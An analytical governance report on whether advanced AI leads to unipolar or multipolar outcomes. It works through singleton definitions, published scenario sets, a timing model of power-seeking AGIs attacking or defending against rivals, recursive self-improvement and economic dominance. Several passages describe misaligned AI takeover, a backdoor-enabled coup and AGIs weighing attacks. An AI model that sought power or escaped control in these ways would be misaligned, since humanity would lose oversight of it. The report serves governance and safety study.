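# Unipolar and multipolar scenarios for transformative AI, and the case for weighting them equally in governance strategy

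## What counts as a unipolar or a multipolar outcome

An outcome is unipolar if one firm, state or artificial intelligence (AI) system ends up so far ahead that nobody else can check it, and multipolar if several actors keep enough power to hold one another back. Funders, research institutes and ministries that work on AI governance have to choose their priorities before they know which outcome advanced AI will bring, and the useful work differs between the two. Rules about who commands a single national AI project achieve little if ten companies in four countries run comparable systems, and years of work on a treaty between rivals are wasted if one of them wins outright. Some measures can also backfire. For example, slowing every laboratory except the leading one may keep dangerous systems out of many hands, but it may also give the leader power that nobody else can check.

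A planner who cannot tell whether a unipolar or multipolar outcome is coming might divide attention equally between them. Whether that is sensible depends on the odds and stakes of each outcome, which mean little until people agree on what counts as unipolar or multipolar. People often define the terms differently, so two forecasters who expect exactly the same events can put 70 per cent and 30 per cent on "unipolar".

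Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect AI that beats people at most cognitive tasks to bring change on that scale. They think the worst dangers come later, when systems far surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity, a stage called superintelligence. Takeoff is the transition, fast or slow, from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level.

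### Singletons and decisive advantages

The distinction goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's use of "singleton", a term he borrowed from set theory, where it means a set with one member. Bostrom (1998) was still looking for a good definition in an online message that November. He said a singleton could contain many independent minds. He also tied the idea to global efficiency, saying that a singleton would be incompatible with a wasteful race to colonise space of the kind the economist Robin Hanson had described.

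*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a short note that a philosophy journal printed in 2006, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

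Many arrangements would count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart. A moral code would also qualify if it spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another and could detect and punish those who broke it. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

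The term "singleton" describes the state of the world, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses a matching term, "decisive strategic advantage", for the state of the race. It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Members of an online reading group found this threshold hard to apply even in hindsight when they discussed KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One suggested that the United States may have held such an advantage just after the Manhattan Project, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that losing a few more cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing a very large chunk of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity to the Germans in 1941 and 1942. If people cannot agree on whether the advantage existed in 1945, even with the archives open, nobody should expect to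 identify one clearly during a takeoff.

Holding the advantage and forming a singleton are also separate events. The holder may choose not to use the advantage, as the United States did if the first of those two readers is right. A singleton could also form through treaties or a slow convergence of values, without anyone ever having a decisive lead.

Bostrom's book also covers the opposite case, a multipolar outcome. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a reference entry on the AI risk discussion site LessWrong, defines this as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Its reading list includes Jesse Clifton's 2020 essay on multipolar deployment and Andrew Critch's 2021 essay on multipolar failure. Bostrom had asked what form civilisation would eventually take, whereas the later writers mostly wanted to know who or what would be in control around the time of takeoff.

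### Whose power to count

Suppose three companies in one country are far ahead of everyone else in AI. The world then has three poles if we count companies, but only one if we count states. The right count depends on whether the government could take command of the companies if it wanted to.

Most writers on geopolitics assume from the start which actors could come out on top. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game between two primary actors, the United States and China, and a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) also concentrates on competition between them. This is reasonable for a study of deterrence, but it means that neither analysis can end with a company on top, because neither includes companies among the primary players.

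*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), includes an ending in which a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them. This world has no effective pole if we count states, but if we count firms, it has several when they can check one another and one when they act as a cartel.

A state that wins a race to build transformative AI can also lose control of it to a small group of insiders. In the reading group on Bostrom's book, KatjaGrace observed that even if the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, a small group inside the project would have found that hard to do. A small group with transformative AI may not face the same difficulty. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible "snap coup", in which whoever controls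 a superintelligent system, perhaps through a backdoor planted by an engineer, subverts the political and military authority above them. Counting states would then miss the actor that matters, which would be a faction with a dozen members.

### Humans and AIs

Counting human factions and AI factions together hides two mixed cases. In the first, humanity is politically united, under a single government or in a firm alliance, while its AI systems fall into camps with different goals. In the second, states remain rivals, but the AI systems they all depend on cooperate with each other more closely than their owners do. The second case is multipolar if we count states, but might be unipolar if we count AI systems.

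The mixed cases matter only to the extent that AIs act for themselves. An AI that reliably does what its operator wants is part of the operator's power, like an army, and isn't counted separately. An AI counts as an actor if it has goals of its own that nobody can override. It is harder to classify cases where an organisation formally commands its AI systems but has come to rely on them for most decisions, because there is no agreed test for when its control has become only nominal.

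### When to count

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life would eventually form a singleton. His main historical evidence was the long progression from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. Because "eventually" could mean centuries from now, one can accept all of this and still expect several powers to compete for as long as any strategy written today could make a difference.

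Reversals can also happen quickly, at least hypothetically. In the "Arms race" scenario that CFG published, the United States combines the insights of its three major AI companies in a crash programme, and by mid-2028 Chinese leaders fear that it will gain an unassailable military edge. In one of the two endings, a nuclear standoff forces a truce. Outside monitors then gain authority with each crisis, the European Union uses its place among them to win advanced AI capabilities of its own, and three blocs begin to balance one another. It would be accurate to call this world nearly unipolar in mid-2028 and multipolar a year or so later.

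A forecast of a unipolar or multipolar outcome is incomplete without a date. For planners, the relevant date is when the outcome becomes hard to reverse, probably around takeoff. A slow takeoff would stretch this transition over many years and make the choice of date more arbitrary.

### Whether an agreement makes one actor out of many

People disagree about how many actors there are when a large number of AI systems with somewhat different values agree on common rules and keep to them.

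One camp counts even similar AI systems as many actors if their values differ in nontrivial ways. They expect such differences to be common because small variations in training data and in the randomness of training could lead to different values. Humans are close to being genetic copies of one another and learn from broadly similar experience, yet they disagree about a lot. The other camp says people distinguish unipolar from multipolar worlds because they worry about conflict and failed bargaining, so how many actors we count should depend on the risk of either. On this view, if the systems are similar enough in outlook to rule out serious conflict, the world works as though it had one actor.

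Bostrom's text supports the second camp. His universal moral code is an agreement among independent agents, and he counts it as a singleton so long as it produces coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour at the level of world society. The EA Forum's reference entry uses the same test, counting humanity as a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent. The first camp can fairly reply that good behaviour so far is weak evidence about what happens when the stakes rise, because parties with different values still have a reason to defect, even after a calm decade.

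People disagree about whether an outcome is unipolar or multipolar partly because they describe it at different levels. Strategists treat the United States as one actor, although it contains some 330 million people with different values, and a psychologist could find several competing impulses in any one of them. This causes little confusion in practice because people know that the federal government can enforce its decisions against a citizen who objects.

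Enforcement seems the best way to distinguish unipolar from multipolar outcomes, whether the actors are AIs or states. Parties to an agreement are still separate actors if one of them can leave, rearm and survive. They are one actor with internal politics if the agreement has its own means of stopping that member and no member can disable them. An international halt to frontier AI is a useful test case. Barnett and Scher propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery to stop dangerous AI development everywhere on demand. States under such a regime would keep their armies and disputes while a joint body controlled one technology. The regime would meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton for AI but for almost nothing else, so "multipolar, with one shared power" is a fairer label.

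### Where a misaligned takeover belongs

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that conflict with those of the people it should serve. A single misaligned system that seized control of the world would meet the definition of a singleton. LessWrong's *Singleton* entry states that a singleton does not have to support a civilisation and may obliterate it on coming to power. On this reading, a takeover is a very bad unipolar outcome.

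Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines and treat AI takeover as a separate category, covered by the extinction doctrine. Adherents of the dominance doctrine believe that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage and keep the system under control. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about the pace and power of the technology but expect humanity to lose control of it. The two groups therefore differ in their technical forecasts about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to act on its operators' goals. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks but leave the system of sovereign states intact.

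Separating loss of control from human tyranny, rather than calling both "unipolar", is useful because they call for different safeguards. A planner who fears tyranny wants checks on whoever runs the leading project, while one who fears a misaligned system wants evidence that the project can control what it builds. But the separate category can overlap with multipolar outcomes, because losing control need not involve a single AI. The pathways that Amadori and colleagues collect range from a sudden coup by one system to a gradual handover in which AI systems replace people in one economic, political and social function after another. The gradual route could end with many AIs in charge and none dominant, which would be a multipolar outcome in which humans are not among the poles.

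Barnett and Scher avoid the problem by treating loss of control as a risk in every scenario. They rate the risk low for a coordinated halt, medium where states deter one another by threatening sabotage, and high for both an American national project and the current light-touch approach. By their ratings, the concentration of development does not by itself determine the risk, since the national project is centralised and the light-touch approach is dispersed.

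The choice of scheme changes the odds a good deal, even when the underlying forecast stays the same. A hypothetical forecaster might give 25 per cent to dominance by a human-run actor, 25 per cent to a takeover by one misaligned AI, and 50 per cent to several human-run powers in balance. If a takeover counts as unipolar, the odds of a unipolar to a multipolar outcome are even. If it is a third outcome and the comparison covers only worlds where humans stay in control, the odds are one to two.

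### The published scenario sets

Several groups have published sets of futures that vary the concentration of AI power. The largest set compared below comes from researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. Each future combines one of two patterns of development, a tight race between several actors or one actor in the lead, with one of four outcomes: AGI empowers the United States, AGI empowers its adversaries, AGI weakens both, or AGI never arrives because development halts. The researchers tested and revised the scenarios through 26 interviews.

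CFG also uses two variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised, and gives each of its five scenarios two endings. Barnett and Scher sort futures by how governments respond to AI. The table places each set on a spectrum from unipolar to multipolar. The placements are based on the scenario descriptions, and some are debatable.

| Set | Towards one pole | Towards several poles | Hard to place | Misaligned takeover |
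|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Scher (four scenarios) | US National Project | Light-Touch; Threat of Sabotage | Off Switch and Halt | A risk in every scenario |
| CFG (selected from five) | Big AI, if its few firms act together | Plateau; Arms race, in its "Multipolar world" ending | Take-off; Arms race, in its "Hot war" ending | One ending of Take-off |
| Pavel and colleagues (eight scenarios) | The New '90s; Authoritarian Advantage | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads; Cold War 2; The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle; Mushroom Cloud Computing (development halts in both) | Closest match: The AGI Coup, in the one-actor row |
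| Amadori and colleagues (three doctrines) | Dominance | Replacement | None | Extinction, a doctrine of its own |

The rows measure different things, so comparisons between them are limited. Pavel and colleagues classify scenarios by who develops AGI, but power can still be uneven in a world with many developers. In their first scenario, which is in the decentralised row, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build robust AGI systems. The United States and its allies then restrict access to chips and other inputs, their rivals struggle to keep pace, and the widening gap shifts the balance towards one bloc.

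Their columns also leave out an outcome in which AGI strengthens the United States and its adversaries in proportion. They considered one but folded it into the first two because they judged that such gains usually favour one side. Cold War 2 comes close, with rough economic and military parity between the United States and China, but they class it as a gain for America's adversaries. A reader who wants to study a stable, even balance has to piece it together from scenarios about one side's advantage.

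The only bid for dominance in Barnett and Scher's four scenarios is American. They have no separate scenario for a Chinese national project that wins, or for a company that becomes more powerful than its government. Their diagram of how one scenario leads to another also assumes that the world avoids catastrophe at each step, so the failures appear only as ratings. They are among the few to make these transitions explicit. They doubt that the light-touch world is stable and expect governments to step in as AI gains strategic importance.

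The CFG scenarios describe the next few years in detail but cover little of what follows. Most end around 2028 or 2029, and Take-off runs to 2032, which is too early to distinguish a balance of power that lasts eighteen months from one that would last a century. In Plateau, AI hits technical limits and settles into narrow uses, and at least in the calmer ending it may never become transformative in the sense defined above. If it doesn't, the presence of several AI developers does not make the outcome multipolar in the sense relevant to transformative AI.

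The three doctrines have the largest gap. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect AI to overturn the military balance and leave one winner, while adherents of the replacement doctrine expect the present order of states to survive because AI does not overturn that balance. Neither doctrine covers a world in which AI remakes military power but several actors still hold one another in check, which is the multipolar outcome that most concerns a governance planner. But Amadori and colleagues set out to classify what experts believe, and they note that many experts hedge across the categories. The gap may just mean that few prominent people have argued for that future.

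The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* builds its five narratives from different combinations of six critical uncertainties, rather than arranging them along a single line. This keeps more of the world's variety but makes the scenarios harder to sort by number of poles. None of the work discussed here is a forecast, so the number of scenarios in each column of the table doesn't indicate how likely that outcome is. Pavel and colleagues prioritised impact over probability when choosing scenarios and don't claim to cover every possibility, and CFG describes its set as "not predictive".

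### A working definition

In this report, an outcome is unipolar if one actor, whether a firm, a state, a coalition or an AI system, holds power that no other actor can check. It is multipolar if two or more actors keep enough power that none can impose its will on the rest. This sets a high threshold for unipolarity. A country that ran most of the world's AI computing but could not disarm a rival's nuclear submarines would only be the strongest pole in a multipolar world. The same was true of the United States in the 1990s, the period that gives RAND's New '90s scenario its name. Anyone who uses "unipolar" to mean only that one actor leads will give a unipolar outcome higher odds.

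An actor is whoever has the final say. An AI that obeys its operator therefore counts as part of that operator, while one that nobody can overrule counts as an actor itself. Parties to an agreement count as one actor only if the agreement can prevent members from leaving. The number of actors at the end of takeoff determines whether the outcome is unipolar or multipolar, and any later shift between the two is a transition that should be dated separately. A takeover by a single misaligned AI is unipolar and a takeover by many is multipolar, but any estimate that includes such takeovers should be accompanied by their share of the probability, because they call for different remedies than human rule does. If the world halts AI development before takeoff, neither outcome has yet occurred.

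## How a lead in AI could become dominance

A lead in AI does not by itself give anyone power that others cannot check. A leader can try to disable its rivals before they can protect themselves, which depends mostly on timing. Or it can try to grow so much faster than they do that no protection within their means will work.

### Attack, lag and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this timing in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*. They consider AGIs that plan strategically and seek power, and ask how likely it is that a single AGI ends up in charge, given that at least one exists. In their model, an attack is any action that permanently disempowers an undefended rival. They use "takeoff" more narrowly than most writers, to mean the period from an AGI's creation until it is freely pursuing its own goals and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. This period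 may end before the AGI is superintelligent.

Their Lag-Attack-Defense model has four durations. Takeoff time is the same for every AGI. Attack time and defence time are how long an AGI needs, after takeoff, to prepare and execute one or the other. Lag is the delay between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's. Counting from the start of the first takeoff, the first AGI can strike after takeoff time plus attack time, and the second is safe after lag plus takeoff time plus defence time. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, so the outcome is unipolar if

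attack time < lag + defence time.

A head start favours the attacker. If the first AGI takes ten days to prepare an attack and the second takes six to prepare a defence, the second is safe only if it started less than four days after the first.

Because of this cancellation, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree with Bostrom, who thought the shape of takeoff mattered. In his example, a project with a six-month lead takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover point, where the system starts to drive most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader is then superintelligent three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape changes none of the durations in their inequality. But their model assumes that an attack succeeds if it comes before the defence and fails otherwise, however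 strong the attacker is. They concede that their result no longer holds if success depends on relative capability, which it probably does.

The cancellation also depends on both takeoffs being equally long. The lag grows by three weeks if the second AGI's takeoff lasts three weeks longer, and it shrinks by the difference if the first takes longer, perhaps because its developers stop to test it.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's best evidence on whether attack or defence is quicker comes from cybersecurity. Suppose a system has a hundred flaws and each side has the resources to find one. The defender is safe only if both find the same flaw, a chance of 1 in 100 if the searches are random. A defender with enough resources to find and fix nearly all the flaws is much safer, so the advantage may shift to the defence as both sides invest more. The runner-up's lag behind the leader depends on how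 many projects are close to the frontier and on whether progress comes in jumps, since a large, unpredictable jump could leave the runner-up far behind.

### Putting probabilities on the durations

Nobody knows these durations, so using the model means assigning probabilities, for example to the six possible orderings of lag, attack time and defence time. In four of them, the attack takes less time than the lag or less time than the defence, and either is enough for a unipolar outcome. In the other two, the attack takes longest, and the outcome could be unipolar or multipolar. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects a lag of months but attacks and defences that take days. This person might put 92 per cent on the four unipolar orderings, and so at least 92 per cent on a unipolar outcome.

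The other way is to give each duration a bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation (SD). The first two rows below are Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples. The third has the same means as the second but much more uncertainty about lag and attack time.

| Lag, mean (SD) | Attack, mean (SD) | Defence, mean (SD) | Chance of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | about 1 |
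| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | about 0.003 |
| 15 (6) | 30 (12) | 3 (1) | about 0.19 |

In the second row, lag plus defence minus attack has a mean of 15 + 3 − 30 = −12. The variances add up to 9 + 1 + 9 = 19, which gives an SD of about 4.4. The outcome is unipolar only if this quantity is above zero. Zero is 2.75 SDs above the mean, so the chance of that is 0.3 per cent. With the wider spreads in the third row, the SD is about 13.5, zero is only 0.9 SDs above the mean, and the chance rises to 19 per cent. The probability is about sixty times higher, although the best guess for each duration is the same.

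Spreading the curves still further would push the answer towards one half, but only because the bell curves are symmetric and, at large spreads, put a lot of probability on durations below zero. The result therefore doesn't support even odds. The follower survives only if the attack takes longer than the lag and the defence put together. Someone with no idea how the three durations compare might give their six orderings equal chances. They should then put at least two-thirds on a unipolar outcome, because the attack is the longest of the three in only two orderings. If the durations are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some common maximum, the figure is five-sixths.

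### Actors who weigh the risks

The simple model assumes that the first AGI attacks as soon as it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it choose, by comparing the expected utility of attacking with that of getting on with its other projects. With a little algebra, it attacks if its chance of victory is greater than

(value of not attacking − value of failing) ÷ (value of winning − value of failing).

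In an invented example, winning is worth 100 to the leader, leaving the rival alone is worth 20 and a failed attack is worth 10. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this order is likely, since a surviving rival could later obstruct or overtake the leader. With these values, the leader attacks if its chance of winning is above 11 per cent. If retaliation lowers the value of failure to −200, the chance must be above 73 per cent. If failing is no worse than not attacking, any chance of winning is enough. The second AGI has an easier decision because going undefended risks permanent disempowerment, so it will almost always defend if it thinks a defence has some chance of being ready in time.

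Little changes if the second AGI can also attack. Its attack could succeed only if its lag behind the leader plus its attack time were shorter than the leader's defence time, and the leader might attack it while it prepares.

Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more. Suppose an AGI knows that the gap is six months but thinks it equally likely that it is ahead or behind. If an attack takes four months to prepare and a defence takes three, the AGI wins if it is ahead (4 is less than 6 + 3) and loses if it is behind (4 + 6 is more than 3). Its chance of winning therefore falls from near certainty to one half. It also has more reason to work on defence, because a rival may already be preparing to attack it. Political scientists often say that better information prevents wars, but here it makes war more likely because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AGIs cannot make and keep bargains.

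They defend that assumption by citing the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational parties may fight if they have private information and reasons to lie about it, or if neither can trust the other to keep a deal. A laggard gains little by making concessions to a leader, because the leader can still attack afterwards. If AGIs could make binding agreements, perhaps because trade offered large gains, a multipolar outcome would be more likely.

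More rivals also make a unipolar outcome less likely, because the attacker has to divide its resources among them and beat them all. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance against each of five rivals, its chance of beating all five would be only 59 per cent. Real chances would not be independent, though, because an attacker fast enough to beat the runner-up is probably fast enough to beat the rivals further behind. The number of rivals may therefore matter less than how close the nearest one is.

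Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also argue that multipolar outcomes are safer for humanity, but their model does not depend on this. A bigger limitation for a governance planner is that they had in mind conflicts between AIs, fought mostly through computer networks. They doubt that the model fits a conflict between AGIs and humans, which would look more like a conventional war. A planner who wants to apply it to companies or states would be using it as an analogy. The model also has only one round, in which a completed defence works permanently, whereas a leader whose lead keeps growing could try again later.

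### How a fixed lag becomes a wider gap

If strength matters as well as timing, a planner needs to know how large a gap a given lag represents. Suppose the leader and the follower move along the same growth curve, with the follower a fixed time behind. The leader's capability divided by the follower's is then

2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

A four-month lag means a twofold gap in capability if capability doubles every four months, and a 16-fold gap if it doubles every month. The table gives some other combinations of lag and doubling time.

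| Doubling time | 1-month lag | 4-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 month | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |

A lead that would be a minor commercial problem for the follower at today's pace could be overwhelming in a fast takeoff, even if the time gap never grows. This is the main reason to think takeoff speed matters.

Something similar happened in the Industrial Revolution, although the countries were on different growth curves. According to the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, income per person in Mali was roughly a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is roughly a twenty-fifth today.

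A 16-fold lead in computing power may be a smaller advantage than it sounds. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, argues that an AI needs to predict its rivals to dominate them, and that the computation this takes tends to rise steeply with the size of the problem. If each extra variable doubles the computation needed, 16 times the computing power handles only four more variables. The advantage then grows with the number of doublings in the lag, here four, and an agent would need a lead of many orders of magnitude to be sure of blocking every move against it.

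Takahashi defines a decisive strategic advantage as having effective countermeasures to all possible moves by opponents, but a leader may be able to dominate with much less. He also allows that a lucky temporary lead could become permanent if the leader uses it to seize resources or technology before others catch up.

### Feedback in AI research

The usual explanation for why growth would speed up is that AI would start doing AI research and so help improve itself. Tom Davidson and co-authors at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, have done much of the modelling of this feedback. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) build on that work to ask whether the feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more researchers or computing power.

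Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms. Earlier discoveries can also make later ones harder or easier to find. These effects add up to the total elasticity, which is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If it is above one, growth accelerates by itself. If it is below one, growth slows unless someone keeps adding researchers or chips.

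The threshold also determines how the gap between two otherwise identical projects with fixed resources changes. Above one, the leading project always has the higher growth rate, so the ratio between them increases. Below one, the trailing project has the higher growth rate, so the ratio shrinks towards one even if the lag in months stays the same.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. They estimate that a 10 per cent rise in research productivity eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about 10 per cent, which adds about 0.65 points to the index. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, those 0.65 points have to raise research productivity by at least another 10 per cent, or about 15 per cent per point. They use AI engineers' reports of their own speed-up to estimate that the actual figure has been around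 9 per cent per point since the launch of coding agents. At this rate, each round of improvement is about 0.6 times the size of the one before, so the effect dies away.

They acknowledge that this is a rough calculation. Self-reported productivity is hard to interpret, and they had no data on how much the laboratories spend on running AI for their own research. They also think the figure has been rising. In July, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, published a note in which two of the co-authors reviewed the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. They found none of these reasons overwhelming and could not rule out an acceleration that was both rapid and long.

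Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not produce dominance. AI could become very good at optimisation that is easy to check, including much of algorithm design, without improving as much at manufacturing, diplomacy or war. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. A laboratory that had one would be far ahead in AI research but not necessarily powerful. They also expect growth spurts. If software already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed.

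The length of a development cycle also limits how fast a leading laboratory can improve. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the delay before an improvement in AI returns as better research in the next system. If each improvement returns twice as much as the rising difficulty of research takes away, the laboratory's extra capability can double at most once per cycle, however much research it does. With a six-month cycle and a two-month lag, the follower would reach the leader's current position before the leader finished one cycle.

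Burtsev also finds that improvements passing between laboratories can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single laboratory is. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.6 of a further improvement there and 0.5 at the other. The combined figure is 1.1, which is above the threshold. If one laboratory keeps learning from its rival but stops sharing, the combined figure drops to 0.6 and the amplification ends. In a field like this, a leader that hoards its discoveries might end the acceleration it was counting on. A laboratory that is above the threshold by itself can hoard without that risk.

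### Dominance after a slow takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could get far enough ahead to dominate even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He assumed, following the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that at several points in the industrial era, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. For instance, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. At the faster pace, a lead of about four months to three years should be worth as much as those 30 years.

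The thought experiment leaves out supply, because Germany in 1939 depended on fuel and trade that the world of 1910 could not have provided. But the more controversial step is getting the lead. Kokotajlo imagined projects that all draw on public discoveries and keep some of their own private. The project with the most private discoveries makes faster progress, so it pulls further ahead without having to make more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. He didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build a bomb. He thought there was a 30 per cent or greater chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world.

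In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later withdrew the key step, explaining that in *Soft takeoff* he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate up a ramp three seconds apart, the distance between them grows but the gap in time stays at three seconds. The formula above describes this situation, which requires every project to rely on its own discoveries. If 90 per cent of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks greatly.

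For example, a project that is 100 ideas ahead in a field that produces 100 ideas a year has a one-year lead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year and the project is still about 100 ideas ahead, its lead shrinks to about five weeks. To keep a three-year lead while progress speeds up tenfold, it would need ten times as many private ideas. He thought this would be about as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

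*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* still supports part of the original conclusion. It treats a lead of a few months to three years as enough for a decisive strategic advantage, and such leads as fairly common. It also suggests that a corporation with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably gain that advantage. It notes that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company might not need to defeat the United States if it could take over the government from inside through lobbying and persuasion. Because so much depends on the share of progress that stays private, a forecaster who uses the lag-to-gap formula should first ask whether the lag will last.

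### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers what happens if AI can do both mental and physical work, so that countries can invest their output in making more workers. Growth might then speed up as an economy gets larger, although most economists don't expect a significant acceleration.

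If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts with twice the other's output will keep that ratio. Davidson's illustration instead uses a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to output. By the time the larger country's output has grown tenfold, the smaller country's has not quite doubled, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 11. No real economy could follow the curve to the point where output becomes infinite, but one country could end up with nearly all the output before then.

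Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries formed a bloc, the bloc would outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have that. Davidson suggests that the United States could also get there alone, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. Eight times 25 per cent is more than 100 per cent, so the comparison presumably applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States a share of about 73 per cent. The comparison assumes that AI would increase American output relative to the rest of the world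 roughly as much as the Industrial Revolution increased Britain's.

No country makes everything it needs, and the supply chain for advanced chips alone runs through many countries. Forethought treats the loss of this trade as a temporary setback for a leading country. If a sudden break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country that had produced more than half of the total would still do so. The leader could also reduce its dependence on trade gradually, or use its strong position to negotiate terms that preserve its lead.

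Control of resources in space could make a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would be hard to catch even after technological progress had stopped. This could lead to lock-in, a state that becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Whether it would lead to dominance is less clear, because a country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of the solar system.

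A single company would find it harder to become dominant. Davidson imagines one with a monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, while everyone else has about $400 trillion. If its factories and robots could copy themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the rest of the world. But he estimates that soon after AGI each doubling would take about a year, so the company would need nine years to overtake everyone else, and competitors and governments would have plenty of time to respond. He later added that rapid improvement in software might let the company start with far more capable AI, which would make the scenario more plausible.

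### Copying, trade and theft

All these routes depend on the leader keeping what it discovers. The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted this, because innovations leak and trade spreads the gains. Forethought treats this as the most serious objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques for its R1 model. OpenAI made its o1 system much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. Rivals can also train models on the outputs of any model whose owner sells access, and they can buy a chip or a robot and take it apart.

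Trade spreads capability even without theft. The most profitable use of American AI might be to tell workers in a German factory how to make better robots with the machines they already have. Those robots, and the next generation they build, would be in Germany. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so most of the new industry would be too, unless there were a deliberate effort to prevent it.

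Davidson thinks that a leading country could prevent this only with a large, well-coordinated effort, including a ban on sales that its own companies would be eager to make. He sees two likely ways such an effort could come about. A small group might seize power in the leading country and run the economy with obedient AI, or the United States and its allies might extend their current export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian states. Forethought says it is unsure how strong diffusion would be after AGI. Diffusion might weaken if AIs replace human researchers, who now spread knowledge by changing jobs, talking to friends and sometimes spying.

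In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, stealing the leader's finished model would cut the lag almost to zero, and the outcome would then depend on whether attack is quicker than defence. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model at scale, and stealing last year's model would only cut the lag to a year. Trade spreads AI more slowly but further, because it gives other countries factories and skills as well as software. I expect theft to matter more if takeoff lasts months, and trade to matter more if it lasts decades.

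### Chips and nuclear weapons

A shortage of chips would slow the feedback loop in AI research. In 2024 about 90 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development went on experiments rather than final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If AI researchers need experiments as much as human ones do, better AI won't speed up research much without more chips. The world's stock of AI chips has been doubling about every seven months. If capability could grow no faster than that, a developer with a four-month lead would be about 1.5 times as capable as its rival, well short of what dominance would require. Takahashi adds that developing new hardware requires physical experiments, which take as long as the underlying physical processes do.

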